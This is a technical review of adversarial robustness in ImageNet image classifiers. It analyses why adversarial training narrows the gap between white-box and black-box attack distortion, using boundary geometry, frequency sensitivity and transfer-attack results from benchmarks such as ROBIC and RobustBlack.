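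Mixup's developers reported more robustness to a one-step white-box attack but none to an iterative one. A one-step attack usually overshoots the decision boundary by a wide margin, so this result is weak evidence about minimal distortion. Mei and colleagues found that mixup lowered ResNet-50's corruption error from 58.5 to 53.4, and that adding a version of AdvProp that needs less compute lowered it to 52.2, but they ran no adversarial attacks.

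Wang and colleagues ran white-box and black-box attacks on ResNet-50s trained on equal parts clean and adversarial images, with the same normalisation for both. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 13.6%, up from 0.04% with ordinary training. Under RayS, a decision-based attack, it rose from 22.5% to 27.4% with 400 queries per image. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 59.3%. These results cover only one budget, so they don't give a distortion ratio.

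No one seems to have measured either distortion for an AdvProp model in 2025 or 2026. This may be partly because researchers now treat the two uses of adversarial examples as separate subjects. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, distinguishes adversarial learning, which aims to improve performance on ordinary data, from adversarial training, which aims to improve robustness to attacks. AdvProp is a form of adversarial learning, and its developers have had little reason to measure how far an attacker must change an image to fool it.

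## Why would adversarial training narrow the gap?

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the images, but this alone wouldn't change the distortion ratio R. If the boundary were flat, both distortions would grow by the same factor. Rahmati and colleagues argue that adversarial training also flattens the boundary, which helps black-box attackers find the shortest way across. The evidence for this flattening is reasonable, but ROBIC's ratio of 3.9 is lower than even a perfectly flat boundary would give, so something else must contribute. Black-box attacks may happen to search among the changes the trained network is most sensitive to, or training may be unable to stretch each class's region very far.

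### The ratio for a flat boundary

Suppose that the boundary near an image is perfectly flat and lies at a distance d. The shortest route to it runs along the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. A white-box attacker can compute the normal from the gradients and needs a change of length d. A black-box attacker moves at some angle to the normal, and c is the cosine of that angle. Each unit of movement brings the image only c units closer to the boundary, so this attacker needs a change of length d/c. The ratio is

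R = (d / c) / d = 1 / c.

The distance d cancels out of R, so R would stay at 28 if adversarial training only pushed a flat boundary further away. To lower R, training must either make the normal easier to find or change the boundary's shape.

An attacker who picks a direction at random does very badly. The squared cosines between any direction and the n axes of image space add up to 1, and we can choose the axes so that one of them is the normal. For a random direction, all n squared cosines have the same average, so the squared cosine with the normal averages 1/n. The typical c is therefore 1/√n, and R is about √n, or 388 for n = 150,528.

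Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this square-root rule holds for linear classifiers, up to a constant and with high probability. It also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They then considered an attacker who can find the best direction within a random m-dimensional subspace of image space. This attacker needs √(n/m) times the white-box distance, which is only 10 times when m is 1% of n.

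Queries also help an attacker estimate the normal to the decision boundary. *GeoDA* (Rahmati et al., 2020) analyses how well this can be done from labels alone. The attacker takes an image on the boundary, adds a different pattern of Gaussian noise to each of K copies, and queries the model on each copy. Patterns that leave the label correct point back into the correct class's region, so the attacker reverses them before averaging all K patterns.

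Each query provides one bit of information. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the average has a length of √(2/π), about 0.8, along the normal. In each of the other n − 1 directions, positive and negative values mostly cancel and leave an error of about 1/√K. Together these errors have a length of about √(n/K). By Pythagoras's theorem,

R = 1 / c = √(1 + πn / 2K).

When K is much smaller than n, c is close to √(2K / πn). With K = 5,000, c is about 0.14 and R is about 7. The error bound in the *GeoDA* paper has the same form and falls as one over the square root of the number of queries.

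### How the measured ratios compare

A ratio of 7 is a benchmark for what an attack can achieve with 5,000 labels on a flat boundary. It doesn't predict the ratio for SurFree, which doesn't average probes.

The geometry that Maho and colleagues describe for SurFree gives a separate rough estimate of R. On a flat boundary, each new direction increases c² by its own squared cosine with the normal, which is 1/n on average. After k directions, c² is about k/n and R is about √(n/k). SurFree uses up to six queries to test a direction and up to ten to refine the angle. At ten queries per direction, 5,000 queries cover 500 directions and R is about 17. At 5 or 16 queries per direction, R is about 12 or 22.

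For comparison, the table uses the distortions that Reza and colleagues measured on an ordinary ResNet-50, divided by 0.10, ROBIC's white-box half-distortion for presumably the same network. CGBA is the closer match to the averaging method because it estimates the normal from one-bit probes.

| Queries | R for averaging, flat boundary | R for CGBA, measured | R for SurFree, flat boundary | R for SurFree, measured |
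|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 40 | 39 | 56 |
| 2,500 | 9.8 | 17 | 25 | 29 |
| 5,000 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 17 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 12 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 6.4 |

The ordinary network's ratios are surprisingly close to the flat-boundary values, though this may be partly luck, because the estimates ignore two effects that could offset each other. Both attacks prefer low-frequency changes, which probably lowers the measured ratios, while curvature may raise them. ROBIC's own ratio for the network is 28, perhaps because ROBIC rounds at every step. Still, a large ratio doesn't require a strongly curved boundary, since a flat one is enough to produce it in a space with 150,528 dimensions.

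The result for the adversarially trained network is harder to explain. Its white-box half-distortion is 2.56. If its boundary were flat, the distortion after 5,000 queries would be about 44 with SurFree and about 18 with the averaging method. ROBIC measured 9.88, which is lower than both.

If the boundary bends away from the image, sideways routes to it are longer than d/c, and flattening it lowers R. Flattening can therefore explain a fall in R towards the value for a flat boundary, but not below it. R can fall below that value only if the boundary bends around the image, which makes sideways routes shorter than d/c, or if the attack's directions are better than random.

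### Evidence that training flattens the boundary

In Rahmati and colleagues' explanation, most decision-based attacks estimate the normal at whatever boundary point they have reached, which is usually far from the one nearest the original image. This doesn't matter if the boundary is flat, because the normal is the same everywhere, but if the boundary is curved, an accurate estimate for that point may still lead the attacker in a poor direction.

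Their direct evidence comes from DeepFool, the white-box attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear. It needed a median of 2 steps on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 4 on the ordinary one, with maximums of 4 and 15 over 1,000 images. The trained network's boundary is also about 17 times as far away, so its scores stay close to linear over a much longer distance.

But DeepFool's step counts are only indirect evidence that the boundary is flat, because they depend on how the scores change between the image and the boundary. Cubing a linear classifier's output leaves the boundary flat, but DeepFool then covers only a third of the remaining distance with each step. If a classifier's output is the distance to a sphere, DeepFool reaches the boundary in one step even though it is curved.

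Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, studied the geometry more closely, but only for small images. They took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples for a few epochs. The decision boundary became visibly flatter in cross-section, and the curvature of the loss, measured around 100 test images, fell sharply.

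As a side effect, adversarial training can make simple attacks almost as effective as elaborate ones. On CIFAR-10, with an l∞ limit of four grey levels, the ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After adversarial training, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%, respectively.

To test whether low curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 trained this way had 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) extends the idea to ImageNet. Its training penalty limits how far the loss departs from a linear approximation near each image, and the resulting networks withstood strong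 attacks with perturbations of up to 4/255.

These experiments suggest a second way flattening could narrow the gap. A curved boundary may bulge towards the image in a few places. A white-box attacker can find these bulges by following the gradient, while a black-box attacker with few queries mostly misses them. Smoothing them away would therefore raise the white-box distortion much more than the black-box distortion. Neither study included the black-box measurements needed to test this.

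### Testing the curvature estimates for ImageNet

Sun estimated the curvature of the decision boundary itself for ImageNet networks, using only their predicted labels. The method runs an attack based on CGBA and fits a circle through the boundary points it finds in a plane. It measures curvature relative to the attack's current distance from the original image, so a curvature of 1 means that the circle's radius equals that distance.

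This relative measure is the right one for explaining R. The conditions under which Fawzi and colleagues prove their rule also depend on curvature multiplied by distance. If training moves a boundary 26 times further from the image, its curvature must fall 26-fold for the boundary to stay equally flat relative to that distance.

Sun reports average log curvatures between 3.2 and 3.4 for an ordinary ResNet-50, and between 0.2 and 2.4 for three adversarially trained ResNet-50s. These must be natural logarithms, because Sun discards curvatures above 1,000, so base-10 averages could not exceed 3. The curvature is therefore about 26 to 31 for the ordinary network and about 1 to 11 for the adversarially trained ones.

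This looks like strong support for the flatness explanation, but the measurements come from targeted attacks, whereas ROBIC's attacks are untargeted. Sun also measured the ordinary network with untargeted attacks, and found a much flatter boundary. These are the results for changes with an l2 norm between 30 and 40:

| Network | Attack | Log curvature | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Targeted | 3.24 | 26 |
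| Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s | Targeted | 0.17 to 0.80 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Untargeted | −0.89 | 0.41 |

Switching from a targeted to an untargeted attack reduces the ordinary network's curvature about 60-fold, more than adversarial training does in the targeted case. Sun gives no untargeted figures for the adversarially trained networks, so the comparison relevant to ROBIC is missing. An l2 norm of 30 to 40 also corresponds to a distortion of 20 to 26, far above the 2.77 and 9.88 at which SurFree finished on the two networks.

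The method also can't detect a boundary that bends around the original image, because all of its circles leave that image outside. Its results depend on the quality of the attack. On CIFAR-10, the average log curvature fell from 1.79 to 1.49 when Sun raised the initial number of queries for estimating the normal from 10 to 40.

Sun warns against treating curvature as a measure of how fast an attack converges. Networks with lower curvature tend to be more robust, yet attacks converge faster on untargeted boundaries, which are flatter than targeted ones. This faster convergence fits the flatness explanation but doesn't show that flatness is the cause, because an untargeted attack can also succeed with any of 999 labels, which makes it easier.

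An older result suggests that adversarial training may have had little curvature to remove. Fawzi and colleagues tested their rule on two ordinary ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, using 1,000 images for each and random subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of all dimensions. The measured distances were on average within 4% of the flat-boundary prediction, so these boundaries were flat enough for the rule to hold up to about ten times the white-box distance. On ordinary networks, however, SurFree finishes at about 28 times the white-box distance, where curvature may still matter.

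### Do the attacks search where trained networks are sensitive?

We can break an image, or a change to it, into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual variations in brightness and colour, and high frequencies are fine detail. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) proposes restricting black-box searches to low frequencies, arguing that they hold most of the content networks use to recognise objects. Many later attacks, including SurFree, do this.

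Rahmati and colleagues found that restricting GeoDA to low frequencies on an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered the median l2 norm of the perturbation from 3.35 to 2.51 at 5,000 queries, but only from 1.06 to 1.01 at 20,000. If adversarial training makes a network relatively more sensitive to low frequencies, the restriction would help more on that network, and R would fall even if the boundary's shape didn't change.

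There is some evidence for such a shift. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) ran a version of DeepFool restricted to changing an image within a chosen frequency band. For ordinary ImageNet networks, the decision boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far in high-frequency ones. Adversarial training increased the distance in every band, but most of all at high frequencies. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 has 35% accuracy under attack. MadryLab lists 35.2% for its l2-trained network when attacked at the perturbation budget used in training, so this may well be the network that ROBIC tested.

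Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also showed that these distances depend on the data, not just the architecture. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in all the images and trained new networks on the result, the close and distant directions mostly swapped too. On CIFAR-10, they found that the adversarial examples made during training contained almost only low-frequency changes, although the boundary moved furthest at high frequencies. They interpret this to mean that small changes to the training images can hide some features from the network, which then stops using them.

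In the flat-boundary model, R for a given attack is proportional to 1/√f, where f is the share of the normal's squared length that lies in the band the attack searches. For a shift in frequency to explain a sevenfold fall in R, f would have to rise 49-fold, which is possible only if f is at most 2% for the ordinary network.

Maho and colleagues let SurFree search half of the frequency patterns. The ordinary networks that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested were more sensitive to low frequencies than to high ones, so f should already be at least a half for the band SurFree searches. Adversarial training could then at most double f, which would reduce R by a factor of no more than √2, or about 1.4. The flat-boundary estimate for SurFree would fall from 17 to no lower than 12, which is still about three times the measured 3.9.

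The real effect could be larger because SurFree also weakens patterns that are faint in the original image. Photographs contain little fine detail, so SurFree's effective band is narrower than a half. The band would have to contain less than about 2% of the dimensions to explain the whole sevenfold fall.

In SurFree's tests, narrowing the band didn't always help on an ordinary network. With wave patterns that span the whole image, reducing the band from a half to a quarter raised the mean l2 norm on ResNet-18 from 15.4 to 21.2 after 1,000 queries. With the small-block patterns that SurFree normally uses, the norm fell slightly, from 10.7 to 9.9. No one seems to have repeated this comparison on an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

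Differences in the frequencies that attacks search could also explain some of the evidence for flatness, such as GeoDA's advantage over HopSkipJump on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. GeoDA has a version that searches low frequencies, while HopSkipJump normally searches all of pixel space. Rahmati and colleagues don't state which version they ran. If it was the low-frequency one, GeoDA's advantage might have nothing to do with flatness.

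### Is there a limit to how far training can stretch a class region?

The conclusion of the ROBIC paper swaps the meanings that its results section gives to white-box and black-box distortion. In the conclusion, Maho and colleagues take black-box distortion to show how far away the class borders are.

On a flat boundary, black-box distortion is d/c, so it depends on both the distance to the boundary and how hard the normal is to find. Neither interpretation separates these two factors, but the ratio R does, because the distance cancels out. However, the conclusion's view of black-box distortion suggests another explanation, which neither Maho and colleagues nor Rahmati and colleagues develop. Black-box distortion may depend less on the distance to the boundary's closest point than on how far away the boundary is in most other directions, and adversarial training may increase that second distance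 much less than the first.

The range of pixel values alone limits the gap for the trained network. If its boundary were flat, random noise would need a distortion of 388 × 2.56, or about 990 grey levels, to cross it, but pixel values only run from 0 to 255. Replacing the whole photograph with a uniform mid-grey changes each value by at most 127.5, and almost any photograph would lose its original label. So an attacker who knows nothing about the model needs at most about 50 times the white-box distortion of 2.56. For the ordinary network, the same flat-boundary calculation gives a distortion of only 39, which fits within the pixel range.

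The trained network's boundary must therefore bend around the image at large distances, but that alone doesn't explain a ratio of 3.9. If the boundary were flat closer in, starting SurFree at 50 times the white-box distance instead of 388 would lower its final ratio only from about 17 to 16. To explain 3.9, the bending would have to continue down to distortions of around 10, where the attack finishes.

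Adversarial training could plausibly narrow the gap because it directly penalises wrong labels only within a set distance of an image. ROBIC's network was probably trained with an l2 budget of 3.0, which corresponds to a distortion of 1.97. On the adversarially trained network, the white-box half-distortion is 2.56, just outside that budget. On the ordinary network, SurFree had already finished outside it, at 2.77. Training would therefore have removed the nearby parts of the boundary that white-box attacks exploit, but affected the parts that SurFree finds only indirectly.

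However, black-box distortion did rise by a factor of 3.6, to five times the training budget. Training evidently changes the decision boundary well beyond the perturbation sizes it uses, though it is unknown how far this effect extends.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Repeating the random-subspace experiment of Fawzi and colleagues on MadryLab's public networks would be a good start. If the decision boundary is flat, the distance to it within a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions is ten times the white-box distortion, which would be about 26 grey levels for the adversarially trained network. A factor well below ten would mean that the boundary bends around the image. A factor near ten would count against the region-size explanation at that scale, but would not bear on the low-frequency explanation, since a random subspace favours no frequency.

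To test the role of frequency, researchers could compare the distances in low-frequency and high-frequency subspaces of equal size. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) provides a version of PGD that keeps the change within chosen frequencies. The l2 version suits this test because l∞ attacks take the signs of the gradient, which spreads some of the change to other frequencies. On a flat boundary, the share f is the square of the ratio of the white-box distance to the distance within the band, so researchers could measure directly how much training raises f.

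An even simpler test would be to run SurFree without its bias toward low frequencies, since Maho and colleagues have already tested a version that draws its directions pixel by pixel. If R still fell about sevenfold after adversarial training, this bias could hardly be the cause.

Testing the boundary's flatness requires the network's weights, even though the attacker doesn't use them. The researcher can use gradients to compute the boundary's normal at the point where SurFree finishes and at the nearest boundary point that a white-box attack finds. If adversarial training narrows the gap by flattening the boundary, the angle between the two normals should be much smaller on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, when the attacks are untargeted and SurFree's endpoints are at the same multiple of the white-box distance.

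## Does a smaller ratio mean less protection against black-box attackers?

A smaller distortion ratio R does not by itself mean less protection against black-box attackers. Adversarial training lowers R because it hinders white-box attackers more than black-box ones, but black-box attackers still need several times as much distortion as before. This stops most of their attacks when the distortion budget is small. Attackers who craft their changes on ordinary networks do especially badly, but they do better if they use adversarially trained networks.

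### Two views of the same defence

Rahmati and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps less against attackers who know less about the network. They consider decision-based attackers more realistic than white-box ones, so the defence would help least against the attackers developers most need to stop. Even so, their black-box attacks needed more distortion on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. This result doesn't show that adversarial training does harm, though the paper's title could suggest it by calling the training a possible "double-edged sword".

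In *RobustBlack* (December 2024, since revised), Djilani and colleagues found that models designed to withstand AutoAttack, which is mostly a white-box test, also resist black-box attacks better. They therefore consider AutoAttack a relevant benchmark for black-box robustness too.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Rahmati and colleagues measure the ratio of two distortions, while Djilani and colleagues measure how often attacks succeed within a fixed budget.

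### A worked example

Suppose an ordinary network has a white-box half-distortion of 0.1 and a black-box half-distortion of 3, so R is 30. If adversarial training multiplies the white-box value by 20 and the black-box value by 3, they rise to 2 and 9, and R falls to 4.5.

ROBIC's exponential curve converts a half-distortion D½ into the success rate s of an attack with a distortion budget B:

s = 1 − 2^(−B / D½).

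For the invented networks, this gives the following success rates, in per cent:

| Budget | Ordinary, white-box | Trained, white-box | Ordinary, black-box | Trained, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 29 | 21 | 7 |
| 4 | 100 | 75 | 60 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 97 | 90 | 54 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 90 |

At a budget of 1, training cuts the black-box success rate to about a third of its original value. The same is true for any budget far below the half-distortion, because s is then roughly 0.69 × B / D½, and tripling D½ divides s by three. At a budget of 30, the success rate falls only from 99.9% to 90%, so the defence looks nearly useless even though the black-box gain is still 3.

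The adversarially trained network is safer from black-box attackers at every budget in the table, even though its ratio is less than a sixth of the ordinary network's. A low ratio is a concern only if it comes from a low black-box distortion, as with Noisy Student in ROBIC.

Djilani and colleagues mostly use an l∞ budget of 4/255, which allows a distortion of up to 4. This lies between ROBIC's black-box half-distortions for ResNet-50, which are 2.77 with ordinary training and 9.88 with adversarial training. The comparison is loose, because SurFree minimises the l2 norm and the two papers probably use different adversarially trained networks. But it shows how a gain of only a factor of 3.6 could turn an attack that usually works into one that usually fails.

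### RobustBlack's results for ResNet-50

In their first experiment, Djilani and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one with 13 black-box attacks, using 5,000 ImageNet validation images. Nine were transfer attacks, with an ordinary Wide ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The other four query the target:

- Square is a score-based attack that changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help.
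- Sign Flip is a decision-based attack that flips the sign of the change at randomly chosen pixel values.
- BASES attacks a weighted ensemble of ten surrogates and uses the target's answers to adjust the weights.
- TREMBA uses surrogates to train a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a change to the image. It then queries the target to search for the best list.

Square and Sign Flip may send up to 1,000 queries per image. BASES and TREMBA are hybrids, since they combine surrogates with queries. These are the success rates at 4/255 for the four query-based attacks and three of the transfer attacks:

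| Attack | Type | Ordinary ResNet-50 (%) | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Transfer | 90.1 | 1.3 |
| GHOST | Transfer | 64.5 | 1.7 |
| UAP | Transfer | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| TREMBA | Hybrid | 89.6 | 3.6 |
| BASES | Hybrid | 81.1 | 2.8 |
| Sign Flip | Decision-based | below 40 | 4.3 |
| Square | Score-based | above 40 | 16.1 |

Every black-box attack has a success rate below 17% on the adversarially trained network, and only Square exceeds 5%. AutoAttack succeeds on about 44% of images against what appears to be the same network, so an attacker with the weights still does far better than any black-box attacker.

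Djilani and colleagues report in their summary that Square's success rate drops from 79% to 16%, but it is unclear whether both figures refer to the same budget. The 16% is the rate on the trained network at 4/255, as a separate table confirms. In the body of the paper, 79% appears only in a description of tests at 16/255 with twice as many queries, where the gap between the two networks narrows, and it could even be the rate on the trained network. The summary reads as if 79% were the rate on the ordinary network at 4/255, which is also plausible, and the paper's tables don't settle the question. It is safer to say that Square's success rate at 4/255 fell from more than 40% to 16%.

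### Does less information always mean a smaller gain?

The exponential curve also allows a rough conversion from success rates to gains. Adversarial training made the network about 9 times as robust to Square if Square's success rate on the ordinary network was 79% at 4/255, and about 3 times as robust if it was 40%. Both gains are below the white-box gains of 17 to 26 reported earlier, as Rahmati and colleagues would expect.

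The gains are much larger for attacks that rely on ordinary surrogates. At 4/255, the gain is about 60 for both BASES and TREMBA. Estimates from the trained network's results at 16/255 are lower, about 45 for BASES and 23 for TREMBA, so the exponential curve evidently fits these attacks poorly. Even the lowest estimate is as large as the white-box gain.

Rahmati and colleagues' rule that less information means a smaller gain from adversarial training therefore doesn't seem to extend to transfer attacks. A pure transfer attacker knows less about the target than someone who can query it thousands of times, yet adversarial training stops transfer attacks almost completely. This is probably because transfer attackers depend on information about a different network. Queries to the trained network provide information about its own boundary, which is more useful when the boundary is flatter. An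 ordinary surrogate still provides attack directions suited to ordinary networks.

More distortion doesn't help a black-box attacker much against an adversarially trained model. At 16/255, the nine transfer attacks succeed on 10% to 16% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and on 71% to nearly 100% against the ordinary one. Extra computation doesn't help much either. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the computing budgets of BASES and TREMBA at 4/255, the success rate of BASES stayed below 3% and that of TREMBA rose only to 5.2%.

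### Protection that better attacks can't remove

A small ratio also helps the defender because it leaves black-box attackers less room to improve. A perfect black-box attack would need only as much distortion as a white-box attack. In ROBIC, that would reduce the distortion needed 28-fold for the ordinary ResNet-50 but only 3.9-fold for the adversarially trained one.

Much of an ordinary network's black-box robustness therefore depends on attackers not finding the shortest route to the decision boundary, and they are getting better at finding it. With 20,000 queries, the CGBA attack of Reza and colleagues needed a median distortion of 0.39 on an ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker who has the adversarially trained network's weights needs 2.56, more than six times as much. If a developer expects attackers to have many queries or good surrogates, the white-box distortion is the safer guide, since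 it estimates the robustness that remains against the best possible search.

### Measuring where transfer attacks stand

Maho and colleagues argue that the success rates of transfer attacks are misleading alone because they don't show whether a surrogate provides a useful attack direction. A change that fools a very robust surrogate is usually large, so it will fool most weaker networks too, whatever its direction.

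They therefore keep only the direction of the change that an attack finds on the surrogate, and measure how far one must go in that direction before the target's label changes. They assume the attacker knows this distance exactly. This slightly favours the attacker, but a real attacker could find the distance fairly accurately with a few queries.

Their score compares the resulting distortion with the target's white-box and black-box distortions. They define it by the areas between curves of success rate against distortion, which are equal to differences between mean distortions. The score can therefore be written as

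T = [D(black-box) − D(transfer)] / [D(black-box) − D(white-box)],

where each D is a mean over the images. T is 1 if the transfer attack is as good as the white-box attack and 0 if it is only as good as the black-box attack. It is negative if the transfer attack is worse than that.

Maho and colleagues computed T for 48 ImageNet models, excluding surrogates from the target's own family. The table shows the average scores for DI, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step so that the change doesn't depend too much on the surrogate's peculiarities. As an example, the last column applies the scores to a target with CoaT-Lite Small's distortions of 0.19 (white-box) and 9.7 (black-box).

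| Choice of surrogate | Average T | Example distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One at random | −0.16 | 11.2 |
| One chosen by FiT | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| The best one for each image | 0.52 | 4.8 |
| Three at random | 0.43 | 5.6 |
| Three chosen by FiT | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| The best three | 0.72 | 2.9 |

An attacker who picks a single surrogate at random would, on average, do better with a decision-based attack. An attacker who uses the best surrogate for each image scores about halfway between the two references. But T is linear, and in the example this attacker still needs 25 times the white-box distortion.

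The attacker doesn't know in advance which surrogate is best. In FiT, the selection method that Maho and colleagues propose, the attacker first sends the target 200 ordinary photographs to see which surrogates classify them similarly to the target. FiT combines this similarity with a test of how well each surrogate's adversarial examples fool the other surrogates. The attacker has to choose a surrogate separately for each image, because even the best single surrogate for a target is the best one for only about 60% of the images.

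MadryLab's adversarially trained ResNet-50 is a very difficult target in this study, although Maho and colleagues point out that its accuracy is low. Its larger distance to the boundary can't fully explain this, since T compares the transfer attack with other attacks on the same network. Its low ratio also exaggerates negative scores a little. With R at 3.9, the denominator of T is about three-quarters of the black-box distortion, so a negative score is about a third larger in magnitude than it would be for a network with a very high ratio. The main reason is probably that the directions taken from the surrogates work poorly against it. None of the other 47 models had standard adversarial training, so the attacker never had a robust surrogate.

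### Robust surrogates and mixed defences

Djilani and colleagues tested attackers who use a robust surrogate model. Robust surrogates made attacks more successful against robust targets but less successful against an ordinary ResNet-50. The perturbation budget was fixed at 4/255, so the difference must come from the direction of the perturbations rather than their size.

Djilani and colleagues found support for this explanation when they compared the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of a robust surrogate than to those of an ordinary one, even when the architectures were very different. The near-total failure of transfer attacks in the first experiment therefore overstates the protection against an attacker who guesses that the target is adversarially trained and can download a similar network. The remaining protection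 is still substantial, since the best attack with robust surrogates succeeded on only about 13% of images against Swin-L, one of the strongest models.

AutoAttack results can be misleading for a defence that combines a robust and an ordinary network. Such an ensemble had the lowest AutoAttack success rate of the nine defended models that Djilani and colleagues tested. Yet most of the black-box attacks with ordinary surrogates succeeded more often against it than against the other top models, and sometimes more often than against older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's ordinary network makes the same mistakes as the attackers' surrogates. Their results with robust surrogates fit this explanation, because most attacks then succeeded slightly less often against the ensemble than against Swin-L.

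AutoAttack is a reasonable guide to large differences in black-box robustness. Across the weaker models in the study, black-box success falls along with AutoAttack success. Among the top four models, AutoAttack's success rates differ by less than three percentage points, and their order is a poor guide to which one best resists black-box attacks.

*TransferBench* (2025) examined attacks that use an ensemble of surrogates and query the target a few times. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it found that existing methods fail to generalize to harder cases, including robust targets, and that refining the attack with queries helps little or not at all. This is consistent with the nearly fivefold reduction in distortion that Prior-OPT got from surrogates, because that attack sent thousands of queries.

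### Can training help against one black-box attacker and hurt against another?

Training can also shift protection between transfer and query-based attackers. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) changed ordinary training settings, mostly on CIFAR-10, without adversarial examples. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, had opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. The table shows results for a single ResNet-18 with an l∞ budget of 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates, and the query-based attack was Square with 500 queries.

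| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Under transfer attack (%) | Under Square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

The lower learning rate made the network much harder to fool with transfer attacks but halved its accuracy under the Square attack. A single number for "black-box robustness" wouldn't show these opposite effects. ROBIC measures R with only decision-based attacks, so R wouldn't reflect the improvement against transfer attacks.

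Zimmer and Karame attribute the trade-off to smoothness, which is how slowly the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes. In their account, a smooth network forces query-based attackers to make larger changes to the image, but changes crafted on smooth surrogate networks transfer to it more easily. The pattern is clearer in the experiments than in the theory. Their formula for the upper limit on transfer success gives a higher limit when the target is less smooth and nothing else changes, which is the opposite of what their account requires. The argument works only if less smooth networks also have gradients less similar to the surrogates', by enough to outweigh this effect.

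Adversarial training also doesn't fit a simple trade-off. It improved accuracy under both white-box and black-box attacks, even though it makes the loss smoother, which by this account should make transfer easier. It moves the decision boundary farther from the inputs, which helps against both attackers, and it changes the direction of the gradients, which helps against attackers who use ordinary surrogate models.

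### Testing against surrogates that nobody has tried

A developer can measure white-box distortion on the finished model, but transfer-attack results depend on which surrogates the tester chooses. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible. They propose using more than two, including at least one whose internal features closely resemble the target's and at least one whose features don't. For convolutional networks, they suggest similarity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, above about 0.55 for the similar surrogates and below about 0.35 for the dissimilar ones.

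They offer this as a framework and report no attacks of their own. RobustBlack's results suggest adding a requirement that tests of an adversarially trained model always include adversarially trained surrogates. Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly as surrogates if only one is adversarially trained, and a selection based on similar features might not include a robust one. Without robust surrogates, the tests will mostly measure how poorly ordinary surrogates work.

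## How much of the gap comes from training, and how much from architecture?

In ROBIC, standard adversarial training changes the distortion ratio R more than any change of architecture does, while AdvProp changes it about as much as swapping one ordinary architecture for another. But the benchmark includes only one network with standard adversarial training. No one seems to have published white-box and black-box distortions for several architectures trained with the same set of recipes, so the effects of training and architecture can't yet be separated properly.

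### ROBIC's claim, tested on the ratios

Maho and colleagues stress "the importance of the training procedure". They point out that ROBIC's four EfficientNets have similar accuracies but differ in robustness by up to a factor of 2, and that adversarial training makes an even larger difference to ResNet-50. They compare the white-box and black-box half-distortions separately. The same models give these comparisons for R:

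| What changes | What stays the same | Range of R | Largest R divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or adversarial training | ResNet-50 | 3.9 to 29 | 7.5 |
| Torchvision's or timm's ordinary recipe | ResNet-50 | 28 to 29 | 1.05 |
| Plain training or AdvProp | EfficientNet-B0 | 14 to 21 | 1.5 |
| Plain training or Noisy Student | EfficientNet-B0 | 12 to 21 | 1.7 |
| Architecture (12 networks) | Roughly, ordinary training | 11 to 48 | 4.2 |
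| Architecture, without AlexNet | Roughly, ordinary training | 21 to 48 | 2.3 |

The architecture rows use torchvision's ResNet-50 and leave out Noisy Student, so each architecture appears once.

A range over 12 networks exaggerates the effect of a typical change of architecture because it compares only the two extremes. Across all 66 pairs of networks, the larger ratio is on average 1.6 times the smaller (geometric mean). AdvProp's factor of 1.5 is similar, while the factor of 7.5 for adversarial training is far larger.

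Training has such a large effect on R mainly because it changes white-box distortion so much. Adversarial training raises white-box distortion 26-fold on ResNet-50, while the 12 architectures differ by a factor of 2.4 at most. The effects on black-box distortion are much closer, with a factor of 3.6 for training and 2.3 for architecture. Architecture therefore matters more than the ratios suggest to a developer who worries only about attackers limited to querying the model.

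### What the ROBIC sample can't separate

The architectures in ROBIC came with different training recipes, so the differences between them aren't purely architectural. For example, SEResNeXt50's black-box half-distortion is 1.8 times that of torchvision's ResNet-50, but only 1.15 times that of timm's. If SEResNeXt50's developers used a recipe as modern as timm's, most of its apparent advantage in black-box robustness comes from training. The choice of ResNet-50 matters less when comparing the ratio between black-box and white-box half-distortions, because timm's recipe raised both by similar factors. SEResNeXt50's ratio is 1.5 times that of torchvision's ResNet-50 and 1.4 times that of timm's.

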